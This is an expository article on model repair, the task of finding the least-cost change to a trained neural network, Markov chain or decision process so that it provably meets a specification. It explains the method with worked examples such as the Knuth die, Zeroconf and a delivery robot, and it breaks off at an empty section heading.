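# Cost-minimising model repair: changing a trained model as little as possible so that it meets a requirement

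## The repair problem and the concepts it needs

Model repair is the task of changing a trained model as little as possible so that it meets a requirement. The model may be a neural network, a controller for a car or a robot, or a table of probabilities describing how a system behaves. Training fits the model to examples or rewards, but a model that fits well on average may still violate a particular requirement, for example that a car behind a slow truck almost always changes lane or slows down. When a check finds a violation, engineers could discard the model and start again, but model repair keeps most of what the model has learned. It treats the correction as an optimisation problem in which the goal is to find the smallest permitted change that makes the model meet the requirement.

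### The general formula

Write M for the original model, M′ for a changed version of it, and φ for the requirement. In the notation of Ghosh, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Model, Data and Reward Repair*, the problem is:

minimise cost(M, M′)
over all M′ in Feas(M)
subject to M′ ⊨ φ

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", and φ is the specification, which is the requirement stated precisely enough for a program to check. The last line is the trust constraint. It is a hard condition, so a candidate that nearly satisfies φ does not count, however little it changes the model.

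The repair cost, cost(M, M′), is a number that grows as M′ moves away from M or performs worse, and engineers can define it in several ways. Feas(M) is the set of permitted changes, or feasible repairs. Restricting this set matters because parts of a model often describe things nobody can alter. For example, the designer of a car controller can change when the car brakes, but not how slippery the road is. If no M′ in Feas(M) satisfies φ, the problem is infeasible.

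*Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) uses a softer formulation with two objectives, meeting the requirement and preserving the model's behaviour. Unlike the hard constraint, this formulation allows a trade-off between the two, so a model whose behaviour is very well preserved may still fall short of the requirement.

### A step with two tries

Suppose a machine performs a step that succeeds with probability p = 0.9, and after a failure it may try once more. The tries are independent, so the machine fails altogether with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and succeeds with probability 0.99. The specification is that it must succeed with probability at least 0.995. The engineers may change p, with the same new value p′ for both tries, and the cost is the distance between p′ and 0.9. The trust constraint becomes:

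1 − (1 − p′)² ≥ 0.995
(1 − p′)² ≤ 0.005
p′ ≥ 1 − √0.005 ≈ 0.929

The lowest-cost repair is therefore p′ ≈ 0.929, at a cost of about 0.029. At that value the machine succeeds with probability exactly 0.995, so the constraint holds with equality. Lowest-cost repairs usually end up on the boundary, because any slack would let the engineers move p′ back towards 0.9 and reduce the cost. If the hardware limited p′ to at most 0.92, the machine would succeed with probability at most 0.9936, so the problem would be infeasible.

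### Markov chains, decision processes and PCTL

The two-try machine is a small Markov chain. A Markov chain has a set of states, one of them initial, and a table that gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. The machine's states are "first try", "second try", "success" and "failure". From "first try" it moves to "success" with probability 0.9 and to "second try" with probability 0.1. The probabilities depend only on the current state, and those leaving any state add up to 1. A repair must preserve that sum, so if it raises the probability of one transition, it must lower the probabilities of others out of the same state by the same total.

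In *Trusted Machine Learning for Probabilistic Models*, Ghosh, Lincoln and colleagues (2016) used a larger chain to model a car that comes up behind a slower vehicle. The chain has seven states: the starting situation, moving left, moving right, staying in lane at the same speed, staying in lane at reduced speed, having moved left, and having moved right. They estimated its probabilities from simulated drives by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make those drives most probable.

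In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent picks an action in each state, and the action sets the probabilities of the next state. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, which may choose at random and may depend on the whole history. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, treat a Markov chain as an MDP with one action per state and note that any policy turns an MDP back into a chain. So a question such as "how likely is a collision?" has a definite answer in an MDP only once the policy is known. Many MDPs also have a reward function, which gives each state or action a score that the policy should maximise.

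Specifications for such models are often formulas of Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (PCTL), a notation for statements about how likely a system is to behave in a certain way over time. A basic formula has a probability bound on the outside and a description of a run on the inside. The description uses operators such as X ("in the next state"), U ("until") and F ("eventually"). The lane-change requirement reads:

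Pr>0.99 [F (changedLane or reducedSpeed)]

The formula requires the probability that the car eventually changes lane or reduces speed to be greater than 0.99. In the seven-state chain, the label "reducedSpeed" is true in one state and "changedLane" in two, and the formula holds if runs from the start reach one of those three states with a total probability above 0.99. F sets no deadline, so a run in which the car brakes far too late still counts. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a real controller would use a version with a time limit. The requirement on the two-try machine is Pr≥0.995 [F success].

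A program called a model checker computes such a probability and compares it with the bound. If p is left unknown, parametric model checking returns a formula in p, here 1 − (1 − p)², which an optimiser can use.

### Neural networks, specifications and verifiers

A neural network passes an input through layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants called biases. In a ReLU network, the layers then apply the function max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. This makes the network piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A repair changes the network's parameters, which are its weights and biases.

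Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, define a property as a set of inputs paired with a set of allowed outputs. A network satisfies the property if every input in the first set produces an output in the second. For example, the input set might contain all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, and the output set might contain all scores that rank the correct label highest. A counterexample is an input in the first set that produces an output outside the second.

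Input sets like this one are infinite, so testing can find counterexamples but cannot show that there are none. Boetius and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of program, falsifiers and verifiers. A falsifier searches quickly for a counterexample, but one may still exist if it finds none. A verifier always finds a counterexample if one exists, so finding none proves that the model meets the requirement. One way to build a verifier is to give each output a score that is non-negative exactly when the output is allowed, then find the lowest score over the whole input set.

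Practical verifiers also run out of time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen tools, with a time limit on each problem. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earned nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. In repair, an "unknown" leaves it unclear whether the changed network meets its specification.

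With these definitions, the general formula becomes a problem of choosing the parameters that minimise the cost while keeping the score non-negative for every input in the set. Each input adds a constraint, so there are infinitely many. For example, *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) minimises the sum of the absolute changes to the final layer's weights and biases, subject to a fairness guarantee.

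Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, formalises a further reason why repair is harder than verification. A verifier knows the weights and searches over inputs, so each unknown is multiplied only by constants. In repair the weights are unknown too, so every node contributes a product of two unknowns and the problem is no longer linear. Wurm places repair in a complexity class believed to be harder than the one containing ordinary verification.

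### Programs, optima and prices

Optimisation researchers classify problems, which they call programs, by the form of the cost and the constraints. In a linear program, both are linear. A quadratic program has a quadratic cost, such as a sum of squared changes, and linear constraints. A nonlinear program may contain any other function. Boetius and colleagues repair linear regression models with quadratic programming. Repairing a Markov model generally leads to a nonlinear program, because the probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

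The difference affects how far a solver's answer can be relied on. A local optimum is at least as good as every nearby permitted solution, while a global optimum is at least as good as every permitted solution. In a linear program, or a quadratic one whose cost is bowl-shaped, every local optimum is global. In a nonlinear program, a local optimum may not be global. For example, suppose the engineers can adjust the two-try machine's tries separately, and a change to the first try costs its size while a change to the second costs 1.1 times its size. Raising only the first try from 0.9 to 0.95 meets the specification at a cost of 0.05, and raising only the second by the same amount meets it at a cost of 0.055. Both repairs are local optima. A solver that reaches the more expensive one will stop there, because every route to the cheaper one passes through repairs that cost more, up to about 0.062.

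The Lagrange multiplier of a constraint is the rate at which the minimum cost rises as the bound becomes stricter. It is zero for a constraint with slack. With a single p′ for both tries and a required success probability b, the minimum-cost repair is p′ = 1 − √(1 − b), and its rate of change with b is 1 / (2√(1 − b)). The multiplier is therefore about 7.1 at b = 0.995 and about 15.8 at b = 0.999. Raising b from 0.995 to 0.9951 moves p′ from 0.9293 to 0.9300, which adds 0.0007 to the minimum cost.

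Economists call these multipliers shadow prices, and engineers can use them to identify which requirement is driving up the cost of a repair. *Trust-Calibrated Certified Repair for Physics-Constrained Decisions under Localized Model Misspecification* (2026) uses them this way in a related problem, finding the least-cost correction of a decision. Its method solves a linear program and reports the corrected decision, along with the constraints that hold with equality and their shadow prices.

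### From model repair to Trusted Machine Learning

In 1999 Buccafurri, Eiter, Gottlob and Leone described how to repair a non-probabilistic model automatically by adding and deleting transitions until it satisfied a temporal formula, but they did not assign a cost to the changes. In *Model Repair for Probabilistic Systems* (2011), Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues introduced the least-cost version of the problem for Markov models. They marked some states as controllable, allowed changes only to the transition probabilities out of those states, and looked for the lowest-cost change that made a PCTL formula true. They also showed that the problem reduces to a nonlinear program. Their examples were models of designed systems, including a protocol for assigning internet addresses.

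In 2016 Ghosh and colleagues, a group from the research institute SRI International and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, applied the idea to models learned from data and named the approach Trusted Machine Learning. A learned model comes with a training set, which gives engineers something else to change when the model itself cannot be repaired. The 2018 paper, with Susmit Jha as a further author, extended the approach to MDPs and their reward functions. The procedure runs as follows:

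1. Train a model on the data in the ordinary way, ignoring the specification.
2. Verify it. If it satisfies the specification, release it unchanged.
3. If it does not, look for the cheapest permitted change to its transition probabilities, or to its reward function where that is the part to correct.
4. If no such change exists, alter the training data slightly, train again and verify the result.
5. If that fails as well, report that these methods cannot satisfy the specification.

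In 2018, Ghosh and colleagues tested one requirement at three different limits and got several of these outcomes. They modelled a three-by-three grid of wireless sensors that pass a message from the far corner to the node nearest the base station, where each node sometimes ignores what it receives. The requirement limited the expected number of forwarding attempts. The learned model met a limit of 100 without repair. It failed at a limit of 40, and the repair lowered the probability of ignoring a message by 0.045 for one group of nodes and by 0.04 for the rest. Model repair was infeasible at a limit of 19, so the procedure turned to repairing the data.

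The example also shows that a repair can mean two things. If the model is itself the controller, the machine will use the repaired probabilities directly. Here the model describes equipment, so the repair is a target, and someone still has to change the real nodes so that they ignore fewer messages.

SRI's patent application *Systems and Methods for Machine Learning Using a Trusted Model* (Ghosh, Lincoln and Ramamurthy, 2017) uses "trust-related constraint" for any property that must meet a certain level of guarantee, reliability or correctness. It adds a step before changing the data, which is to try larger changes to the model if small ones fail. It also describes a trust score, which may be the percentage of constraints the model satisfies, and a model passes once its score exceeds a threshold. With several constraints and a threshold below 100, a model could pass while violating one of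 them, which would violate the general formula. SRI International's patent, granted in 2021 under the same title, includes a claim much closer to the formula, in which the modified model "minimizes a cost function while satisfying" the constraint.

### Verification, retraining and shields

Verification determines whether a model meets its specification but doesn't change the model. Repair requires verification both before and after the change, because a plausible correction can still fail to meet the specification. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), a study of models that predict ground movement, reports a fix that forced predictions to rise or fall consistently with an input. The fix made the models meet one of four specifications but left the other three violated, which only a second round of verification revealed.

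Retraining gives no control over where the model changes. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, argue that it alters a policy globally and may introduce new failures, whereas a repair is meant to keep as much of the original behaviour as possible.

A shield leaves the policy unchanged and blocks or overrides its unsafe actions while the system runs. It works with any policy, including one that nobody can inspect. The SRI inventors objected that such run-time checks are costly, can cause delay and may force larger safety margins than necessary. A shield that looks only one step ahead can also act too late: Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car already moving too fast to stop before an obstacle. Shields that compute in advance which states are still safe avoid this problem. But Heck and colleagues prove that, when the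 specification allows a small probability of failure, no shield can both guarantee that bound in every MDP and leave every safe policy unchanged. The bound applies to all the runs a policy might produce, while a shield observes only the current one. Repair starts from a known policy, so a verifier can assess all of its possible runs before deployment.

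## How the cost is measured and which changes are allowed

In the general formula, engineers choose how to measure the cost of a repair and which changes to allow. A fault usually has many possible repairs, and these two choices determine which one has the lowest cost.

In the table below, vᵢ is the change to parameter i, wᵢ is a positive weight, and x is a random input of the kind the model will receive in use.

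| Repair cost | Formula | Repair it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of squares | Σ wᵢ vᵢ² | Many small changes, mostly to parameters with low weights |
| Sum of absolute values | Σ abs(vᵢ) | Changes to few parameters, some of them large |
| Largest change | max abs(vᵢ) | Changes of similar size to many parameters |
| Number of parameters changed | number of i with vᵢ ≠ 0 | Changes of any size, confined to as few parameters as possible |
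| Training loss | loss of M′ on the training data | Good performance on the task, however far the parameters move |
| Probability of disagreement | Pr[M(x) ≠ M′(x)] | The same answers as before on most inputs |

Some costs suit one kind of model, such as KL divergence for policies or the effect of weight changes on stored inputs for language models.

### Measuring the change in the parameters

When the cost is the sum of squared changes, large changes raise it disproportionately. Changing one parameter by 0.1 has a cost of 0.01, while changing two by 0.05 each has a total cost of 0.005, so the lowest-cost repair tends to spread the correction over several parameters. When the cost is the sum of absolute changes, both options have a cost of 0.1. The lowest-cost repair then mainly changes the parameters that have the most effect per unit of change, and often leaves the others exactly as they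 were. In *Abstract Model Repair for Probabilistic Systems*, Chatzieleftheriou and Katsaros (2018) measure the cost of repairing a Markov chain as the sum of the absolute changes to all its transition probabilities.

In an example from *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), four weights in one layer of a small network can be changed. Minimising the sum of absolute changes moves two of them, by 0.6 and about 1.13. Under the same constraints, minimising the sum of squared changes moves three, by 0.6, 0.78 and 0.52. Minimising the largest change moves the same three by 0.6, 0.68 and 0.68.

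One measure of cost is the number of parameters changed, regardless of how much each one changes. Wurm uses this measure to formalise repair, asking whether a network can meet its specification if at most k parameters change. The motive is that a small patch should leave the rest of the network's safety case intact. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) includes a test on a clinical prediction network with 209 parameters. The network's scores for one subgroup of patients were too low, and the repair had to raise them by 1.6 in log-odds, a scale for probabilities. A script that turned one hidden unit into a switch for the subgroup changed 29 parameters and raised the scores by 1.51, while other patients' scores moved by 0.13. Fine-tuning changed 207 parameters and raised the subgroup's scores by 1.20. The test covered one fault in one small network, so it shows only that a repair confined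 to few parameters can be accurate.

For neural networks, Boetius and colleagues allow the cost to be either the distance from the original parameters or the training loss. Training loss measures how well the repaired network performs on the training data, so it does not penalise distance from the original network or errors on inputs missing from that data. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) makes performance a constraint instead of a cost, so accuracy on clean data may fall by at most a chosen tolerance. All networks within the tolerance count as equally good, even if some lose less accuracy than others.

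### The Knuth die

Bartocci and colleagues use a weighted sum of squares, and they show what the weights do with a method by Donald Knuth and Andrew Yao for simulating a six-sided die with a fair coin. The first toss decides whether the result will be in the lower half (1, 2 or 3) or the upper half. In the lower half, the second toss leads either to a state that can produce a 1 or to a state that produces a 2 or a 3. From the state that can produce a 1, the third toss either does so or sends the process back to the second toss. If a, b and c are the probabilities that the three tosses go the way that leads to a 1, then:

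Pr(1) = abc / (1 − b(1 − c))

The denominator accounts for the runs that go back and try again. With a fair coin, all three probabilities are 0.5 and the formula gives 1/6. The specification is that the probability of a 1 must be at most 1/8, and the engineers may bias each of the three tosses separately. Bartocci and colleagues solved the problem twice, with different weights on the three changes:

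| | First toss (a) | Second toss (b) | Third toss (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repair with weights [1 1 1] | 0.458 | 0.444 | 0.470 |
| Repair with weights [10 5 1] | 0.488 | 0.466 | 0.394 |

Both repairs reduce the probability of a 1 to about 1/8. With equal weights, the second toss changes most because it has the greatest effect on that probability. With weights [10 5 1], a change to the first toss costs ten times as much as the same change to the third, so the repair mostly changes the third toss. The weights also affect the other faces. The first toss alone determines how often the die lands in its lower half, which happens 45.8% of the time with equal weights and 48.8% with weights [10 5 1]. Engineers who want to keep the two halves balanced would therefore put a high weight on the first toss.

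Which repair is better depends on the weights used to measure the cost. Under equal weights, the cost is about 0.0125 for the [10 5 1] repair and 0.0058 for the [1 1 1] repair. Under weights [10 5 1], it is about 0.018 for the [10 5 1] repair and 0.034 for the [1 1 1] repair.

A sum of absolute values would give a third answer, changing only the second toss, to 0.4. A count of changed parameters would not single out one repair, because changing any one toss is enough (the first to 0.375, the second to 0.4 or the third to 0.333) and all three repairs have a count of one.

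### Trading the cost against a reward

Bartocci and colleagues also define a Max-Profit version of the problem for Markov models with rewards. It maximises e − g, where e is the expected reward of the repaired model and g is the repair cost. The repaired model must still satisfy the specification, but the repair may change the model more than the specification requires if the extra reward exceeds the extra cost.

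Bartocci and colleagues use the example of Zeroconf, a protocol for assigning internet addresses. A new host picks one of K addresses at random. If m hosts are already on the network, the address is taken with probability q = m/K. The new host asks the others whether they are using it, and each query goes unanswered with probability p. After n unanswered queries, the new host treats the address as free. Bartocci and colleagues set n = 3 and p = 0.1, started from q = 0.6, and allowed only q to change. The best trade-off was q = 0.5002, which reduced the expected number of steps before the protocol finishes from 6.15 to 5.1. For a fixed number of hosts, this requires about 20% more addresses.

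Such a result depends on the relative weight of the two terms. Someone has to decide how large a change in q is worth one step saved, and a larger weight on changes in q would give an answer closer to 0.6.

### Counting changed decisions: the DIGITS method

*Repairing Decision-Making Programs Under Uncertainty* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews, 2017) measures how many decisions a repair changes, which none of the parameter costs does. The cost is the probability that the old and new programs give different answers to the same random input. The paper's method, distribution-guided inductive synthesis (DIGITS), repairs programs that answer yes or no, including trained classifiers, when the specification concerns the probabilities of those answers.

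Albarghouthi and colleagues illustrate this with a program that hires applicants from universities ranked 1 to 10. A tenth of applicants belong to a minority. University ranks follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, centred on 10 for the majority and 15 for the minority. The specification requires the minority's hiring rate to be more than 0.8 times the majority's. Under these assumptions the ratio is about 0.72, although they give 0.6, and either figure violates the specification. Hiring everyone would satisfy the specification but change the decision for 69% of applicants. The repair may change only the values of the two cut-offs, 1 and 10.

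DIGITS works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of inputs from the assumed distribution.
2. For every way of labelling these inputs "yes" or "no", ask a logic solver for constants that make the program give those answers.
3. Check each resulting program against the specification with a probabilistic verifier, and compute how often it disagrees with the original.
4. Return the program that satisfies the specification with the least disagreement.

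In the hiring example, the best of three candidate programs accepts applicants from the top 15 universities. The ratio becomes 0.83, and about 19% of applicants get a different decision. This program is not optimal, because a cut-off of 14 would also satisfy the specification and change only 15.5% of decisions. Larger samples help because they distinguish programs that agree on a small sample. Albarghouthi and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, DIGITS very probably finds a program close to any correct program whose near neighbours are all also correct. The optimum usually lies on the boundary between correct and incorrect programs, so some of its neighbours are incorrect and DIGITS can only approach it.

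With n sample inputs there are 2ⁿ possible labellings, too many to try. DIGITS therefore adds the inputs one at a time and abandons a partial labelling as soon as no program fits it. In *Efficient Synthesis with Probabilistic Constraints*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) explain why this works, using programs that accept only the numbers from 0 up to a cut-off. No such program can accept 0.6 and reject 0.4, so these two inputs have three possible labellings instead of four. In general, m inputs have m + 1 possible labellings, and DIGITS calls the solver m(m + 1)/2 times. For 50 inputs that is 1,275 calls, compared with about 10¹⁵ labellings. Drews and colleagues prove that the number of calls grows only polynomially with the number of inputs for any set of programs with a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the set can produce.

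In the 2017 tests, DIGITS repaired classifiers that predicted whether a person had a high income. The specification required the rate of "high income" predictions for women to be at least 0.85 times the rate for men. In 18 runs of about ten minutes each, the repaired classifiers disagreed with the originals on 3% to 20.4% of inputs. The 2019 version skips labellings that differ too much from the original program's answers. In the same ten minutes, it processed larger samples on all 18 problems and found better repairs for ten of them.

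### The permitted set

Bartocci and colleagues describe the permitted changes to a Markov chain with a table Z, which they add to the table P of transition probabilities. Each entry of Z is either zero or a combination of adjustable parameters. For a chain with three states, Z might have these rows:

(0, v₁, −v₁)
(0, 0, 0)
(v₂, v₃, −(v₂ + v₃))

A state is controllable if its row of Z has a nonzero entry, so here the first and third states are controllable. Every row of Z adds up to zero, so every row of P + Z still adds up to one. The same parameter may appear in several rows. In the die example, several states can use the same biased coin, and changing its bias changes all of them.

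The definition also forbids adding or removing transitions, so zero probabilities must stay zero and positive probabilities must stay positive. Every run possible before the repair therefore remains possible afterwards. If the original chain can reach a collision, a repair can make the collision less likely but cannot rule it out. Ghosh and colleagues keep this rule and let users set upper and lower bounds on each change, so that the solver considers only small corrections.

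Other definitions allow changes to the model's structure. *Model Repair Revamped* (2021) treats Markov chains as the behaviour of probabilistic programs, and a repair may change a program's control structure as well as its probabilities. *Abstract Model Repair* (2015) covers models without probabilities. Its cost counts the states and transitions that a repair adds or removes, plus the remaining states whose labels it changes.

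Allowing more kinds of change cannot raise the minimum cost, because all the earlier candidates are still available. In an example from *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), the minimum cost of repairing a small network, measured as a sum of absolute changes, is 2.21 if only one layer may change and 2.11 if two may. But a larger set of candidates takes longer to search. For one of the income classifiers, DIGITS found a repair with 4% disagreement when it could adjust two constants. When it could adjust five, the best repair it found within the time limit had 19.7% disagreement, even though the larger set also contained the 4% repair.

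### Whether a small change keeps behaviour close

Engineers usually minimise the change in a model's parameters because they expect a small change to keep its behaviour similar. Bartocci and colleagues support this with a proposition that the original and repaired chains are ε-bisimilar, where ε is the largest value in Z. Ghosh and colleagues restate the result for MDPs and take it to mean that the probability of any path stays within ε of its original value.

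A repair can change the probability of a path by more than it changes any single transition probability. Suppose a path consists of two steps, each with probability 0.9, and a repair raises both to 0.95. No transition probability changes by more than 0.05, but the probability of the path rises by 0.0925, from 0.81 to 0.9025.

ε-bisimilarity limits how much two states can differ in a single step. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) defines it by two conditions. The two states must have the same label. Also, for any set A of next states, the probability of entering A from either state may exceed, by at most ε, the other state's probability of entering the set of all states that are ε-bisimilar to a member of A.

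Because the definition covers sets of states, increases within a row add up. For example, a repair might change a state's four transition probabilities from 0.25 each to 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Each entry then changes by only 0.05, but the probability of entering one of the first two states rises by 0.1. The largest entry in Z can therefore be too small for ε, while the largest total increase in any row is a safe value.

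For an event decided within k steps, Spork and colleagues cite a bound of 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ on the difference in probability. With ε = 0.05, the bound rises from 0.0975 for two steps, which covers the example above, to 0.40 for ten steps and 0.92 for fifty. Some chains reach the bound exactly, so no smaller bound holds for every chain.

For an event with no time limit, the difference is at most ε times the expected number of steps until the run reaches either the goal or a dead end, a state from which the goal is unreachable. This bound holds only if dead ends have their own label. Without one, ε-bisimilarity can match a state that is certain to reach the goal with one that never reaches it. A repair that neither adds nor removes transitions keeps the same states as dead ends, so engineers can label them in both chains and apply the bound.

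Small changes therefore matter most in systems that run for a long time before reaching an outcome. Suppose that, at each step, a process succeeds with probability 0.01, fails with probability 0.01 and otherwise continues. Its probability of eventual success is 0.5. If the chance of success per step falls by half a percentage point to 0.005, and the chance of failure rises by the same amount to 0.015, the probability of eventual success drops to 0.25.

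Large changes to parameters can also have little effect. If only one run in a thousand visits a certain state, replacing all the transition probabilities out of that state changes the probability of any event by at most 0.001. In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's outputs exactly the same, even though the distance between the old and new parameters is large.

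Parameter distance can still guide a search. DIGITS uses its solver to search for constants that differ little, in relative terms, from the original ones. Albarghouthi and colleagues ran it on one classifier with 20 random seeds and found that this preference led to closer repairs sooner. DIGITS then chooses between candidates by how often they disagree with the original model.

For Markov chains, engineers could use a behavioural distance as the cost, but the standard one, the probabilistic bisimilarity distance, can jump when transition probabilities change slightly. Such jumps would violate Bartocci and colleagues' requirement that the cost be continuous and differentiable. Fatmi and Kiefer (2026), in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, show exactly when the distance is continuous and that checking this adds little to the work of computing it.

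### Probabilities that describe the world

The main objection to repairing a learned Markov model is that many of its probabilities describe the world, and editing the model does not change the world. Suppose that engineers estimated the two-try machine's success rate of 0.9 from 1,000 tries. The repaired value of 0.929 would be about three standard errors above their estimate. The repaired model would satisfy the specification but no longer describe the machine well, so a proof about the model would not apply to the machine.

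A repair of a Zeroconf model by Chatzieleftheriou and Katsaros includes a change that the protocol's designer may be unable to make. In the original model, a new host ended up with a valid address with probability 0.32, but the specification required at least 0.99 with ten queries. The repair raised the probability of picking a free address from 0.3 to 0.71, which a designer could achieve with a larger pool of addresses. It also lowered the probability that a query goes unanswered from 0.99 to 0.58. That probability depends on the network and the other hosts.

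A repair should change only parameters that a designer controls. Bartocci and colleagues follow this rule in their model of the Kaminsky attack, in which an intruder sends false replies to a server that looks up internet addresses. A false reply succeeds if it matches the identification number of the server's request. The proposed defence makes the intruder guess a randomly chosen port number as well. The model also includes the popularity of the requested names and the rate of other legitimate requests, but the server's operator controls neither, so the repair can change only the number of ports to choose from.

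The specification limited the probability of a successful attack to 0.05. The smallest number of ports that met this limit ranged from 5, when the server made one request, to 47, when it made ten. An operator can apply these numbers directly.

This reply relies on engineers to classify the parameters correctly, because an optimiser cannot distinguish a setting from a measurement. Ghosh and colleagues note that what counts as repairable depends on the application, but the probabilities they adjusted in their sensor network came from recorded traffic. If those probabilities partly reflect radio interference, changing the nodes' software may not be enough to carry out the repair.

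Excluding the parameters that nobody controls can also force a much larger change to the others. In Chatzieleftheriou and Katsaros's model, if 99% of queries still go unanswered, the probability of picking an address already in use must fall from 0.7 to about 0.011. With the same number of hosts, that would require a pool of addresses more than sixty times as large.

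## Turning a temporal requirement into an equation

Optimisers work with numerical constraints, but the trust constraint for a Markov model is a formula of temporal logic. In 2018 Ghosh and colleagues called this constraint the main bottleneck in model repair. Bartocci and colleagues remove it with parametric model checking, which turns a requirement such as "the probability of eventually reaching these states is at least b" into an inequality:

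f(v) ≥ b

Here v is the list of unknown changes to the transition probabilities, and f is a ratio of two polynomials in those unknowns.

### A delivery robot, worked by hand

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel down a corridor and through a door. From the corridor, it reaches the door with probability 0.8; otherwise it gets stuck permanently. At the door, it gets through and delivers the parcel with probability 0.5; otherwise it rolls back into the corridor and starts again. The specification is Pr≥0.75 [F delivered].

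With the states in the order corridor, door, delivered, stuck, the first two rows of the transition table P are:

corridor: (0, 0.8, 0, 0.2)
door: (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0)

The engineers can adjust the robot's behaviour in both places, so the table of changes Z has two unknowns:

corridor: (0, v₁, 0, −v₁)
door: (−v₂, 0, v₂, 0)

The rows for "delivered" and "stuck" contain only zeros. Adding the two tables gives a parametric Markov chain in which the robot reaches the door with probability 0.8 + v₁ and gets through it with probability 0.5 + v₂.

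The next step is state elimination, which removes the intermediate states one at a time without changing the probability of reaching the goal. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, describe it as two operations. The first replaces each two-step route through a state with a direct shortcut, whose probability is the product of the two steps. Removing "door" creates two shortcuts from the corridor:

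corridor to delivered: (0.8 + v₁)(0.5 + v₂)
corridor to corridor: (0.8 + v₁)(0.5 − v₂)

The second shortcut is a loop, and the other operation removes it. Call the loop's probability x. Before it leaves the corridor for good, the robot may go round the loop any number of times, including none. The probabilities of these cases add up to a geometric series:

1 + x + x² + x³ + … = 1 / (1 − x)

Removing the loop therefore means dividing the other probabilities out of the corridor by 1 − x. Only one route to the goal remains, and its probability is the formula:

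f(v) = (0.8 + v₁)(0.5 + v₂) / (1 − (0.8 + v₁)(0.5 − v₂))

With no changes, f = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.667, which is below 0.75. Since the denominator is positive, both sides of f(v) ≥ 0.75 can be multiplied by it, and the trust constraint simplifies to:

(0.8 + v₁)(0.875 + 0.25v₂) ≥ 0.75

If the cost is v₁² + v₂², the minimum-cost repair is v₁ ≈ 0.054 and v₂ ≈ 0.013. This repair mostly improves the robot's chance of reaching the door, because the robot can try again after failing at the door but not after getting stuck.

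We can also reach the same formula by writing an equation for each state. If c is the probability of eventual delivery from the corridor and d is the probability from the door, then c = (0.8 + v₁)d and d = (0.5 − v₂)c + (0.5 + v₂). Substituting the second equation into the first and solving for c gives f. State elimination is in effect Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, with polynomials in place of numbers.

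Bartocci and colleagues use the other method, by Daws, which describes all successful runs with a regular expression, a notation for patterns of steps. If A is the move to the door, B the move back and C the delivery, the successful runs are (AB)*AC, where the star means "repeated any number of times". The method turns this expression into f by multiplying the probabilities of consecutive steps and adding those of alternatives. A starred part becomes 1 / (1 − x), where x is the probability of one repetition.

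### Other kinds of requirement

The same procedure covers most of PCTL. For "A until B", the model checker turns every state where the requirement has already failed into a dead end, then computes the probability of reaching B. If the requirement has a time limit, the formula contains only addition and multiplication, with no 1 / (1 − x) terms, because a run can go round a loop only a limited number of times. Expected rewards, such as the average number of steps before delivery, also come from one linear equation per state.

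Requirements are harder to convert when they are nested, as in "with probability 0.9, reach a state from which a crash has probability below 0.01". The set of states that satisfy the inner part depends on v, so no single formula covers every repair. Hutschenreiter, Baier and Klein (2017), in *Parametric Markov Chains*, treat each possible set of states as a separate case, which takes exponential time. Bartocci and colleagues' reduction covers only requirements without nesting.

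In an MDP, the requirement usually has to hold for the best or the worst policy, and the parameters can change which policy that is. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* that f then consists of several pieces, each valid for the parameter values at which one policy is optimal. Ghosh and colleagues therefore reduce MDP repair to a set of optimisation problems instead of one.

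### The nonlinear program

Once f is known, the repair problem for a Markov chain becomes an ordinary nonlinear program. Bartocci and colleagues write it as follows:

minimise g(v)
subject to f(v) ∼ b
and 0 < y(v) < 1 for every changed entry y of P + Z

The first line minimises the repair cost g. The second is the trust constraint, where ∼ is the specification's comparison operator (<, ≤, > or ≥). The third keeps every changed entry a valid probability and prevents the repair from adding or deleting transitions. Z already preserves the row sums, so no constraint is needed for them. For the robot, the third line becomes −0.8 < v₁ < 0.2 and −0.5 < v₂ < 0.5.

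The third line also keeps f valid, since the formula holds only while the chain has the same transitions as the original. Suppose the robot always reaches the door, so that 0.8 + v₁ = 1. Then f simplifies to (0.5 + v₂) / (0.5 + v₂), which equals 1 as long as the robot has any chance of getting through. This is correct, because a robot that never gets stuck will eventually succeed. But if the chance of getting through is zero, the robot never delivers anything, so the true probability jumps from 1 to 0 and the formula becomes 0/0.

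Bartocci and colleagues used the tool PARAM to derive f and the solver Ipopt to solve the program. They suggest starting the search at v = 0, the unrepaired model. If the solver finds no permitted solution from there, the analyst has to try another starting point or prove that no permitted solution exists. Because all the unknowns have bounds, a constraint solver that searches their whole range can also check whether a local optimum is global.

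### The lane-change controller

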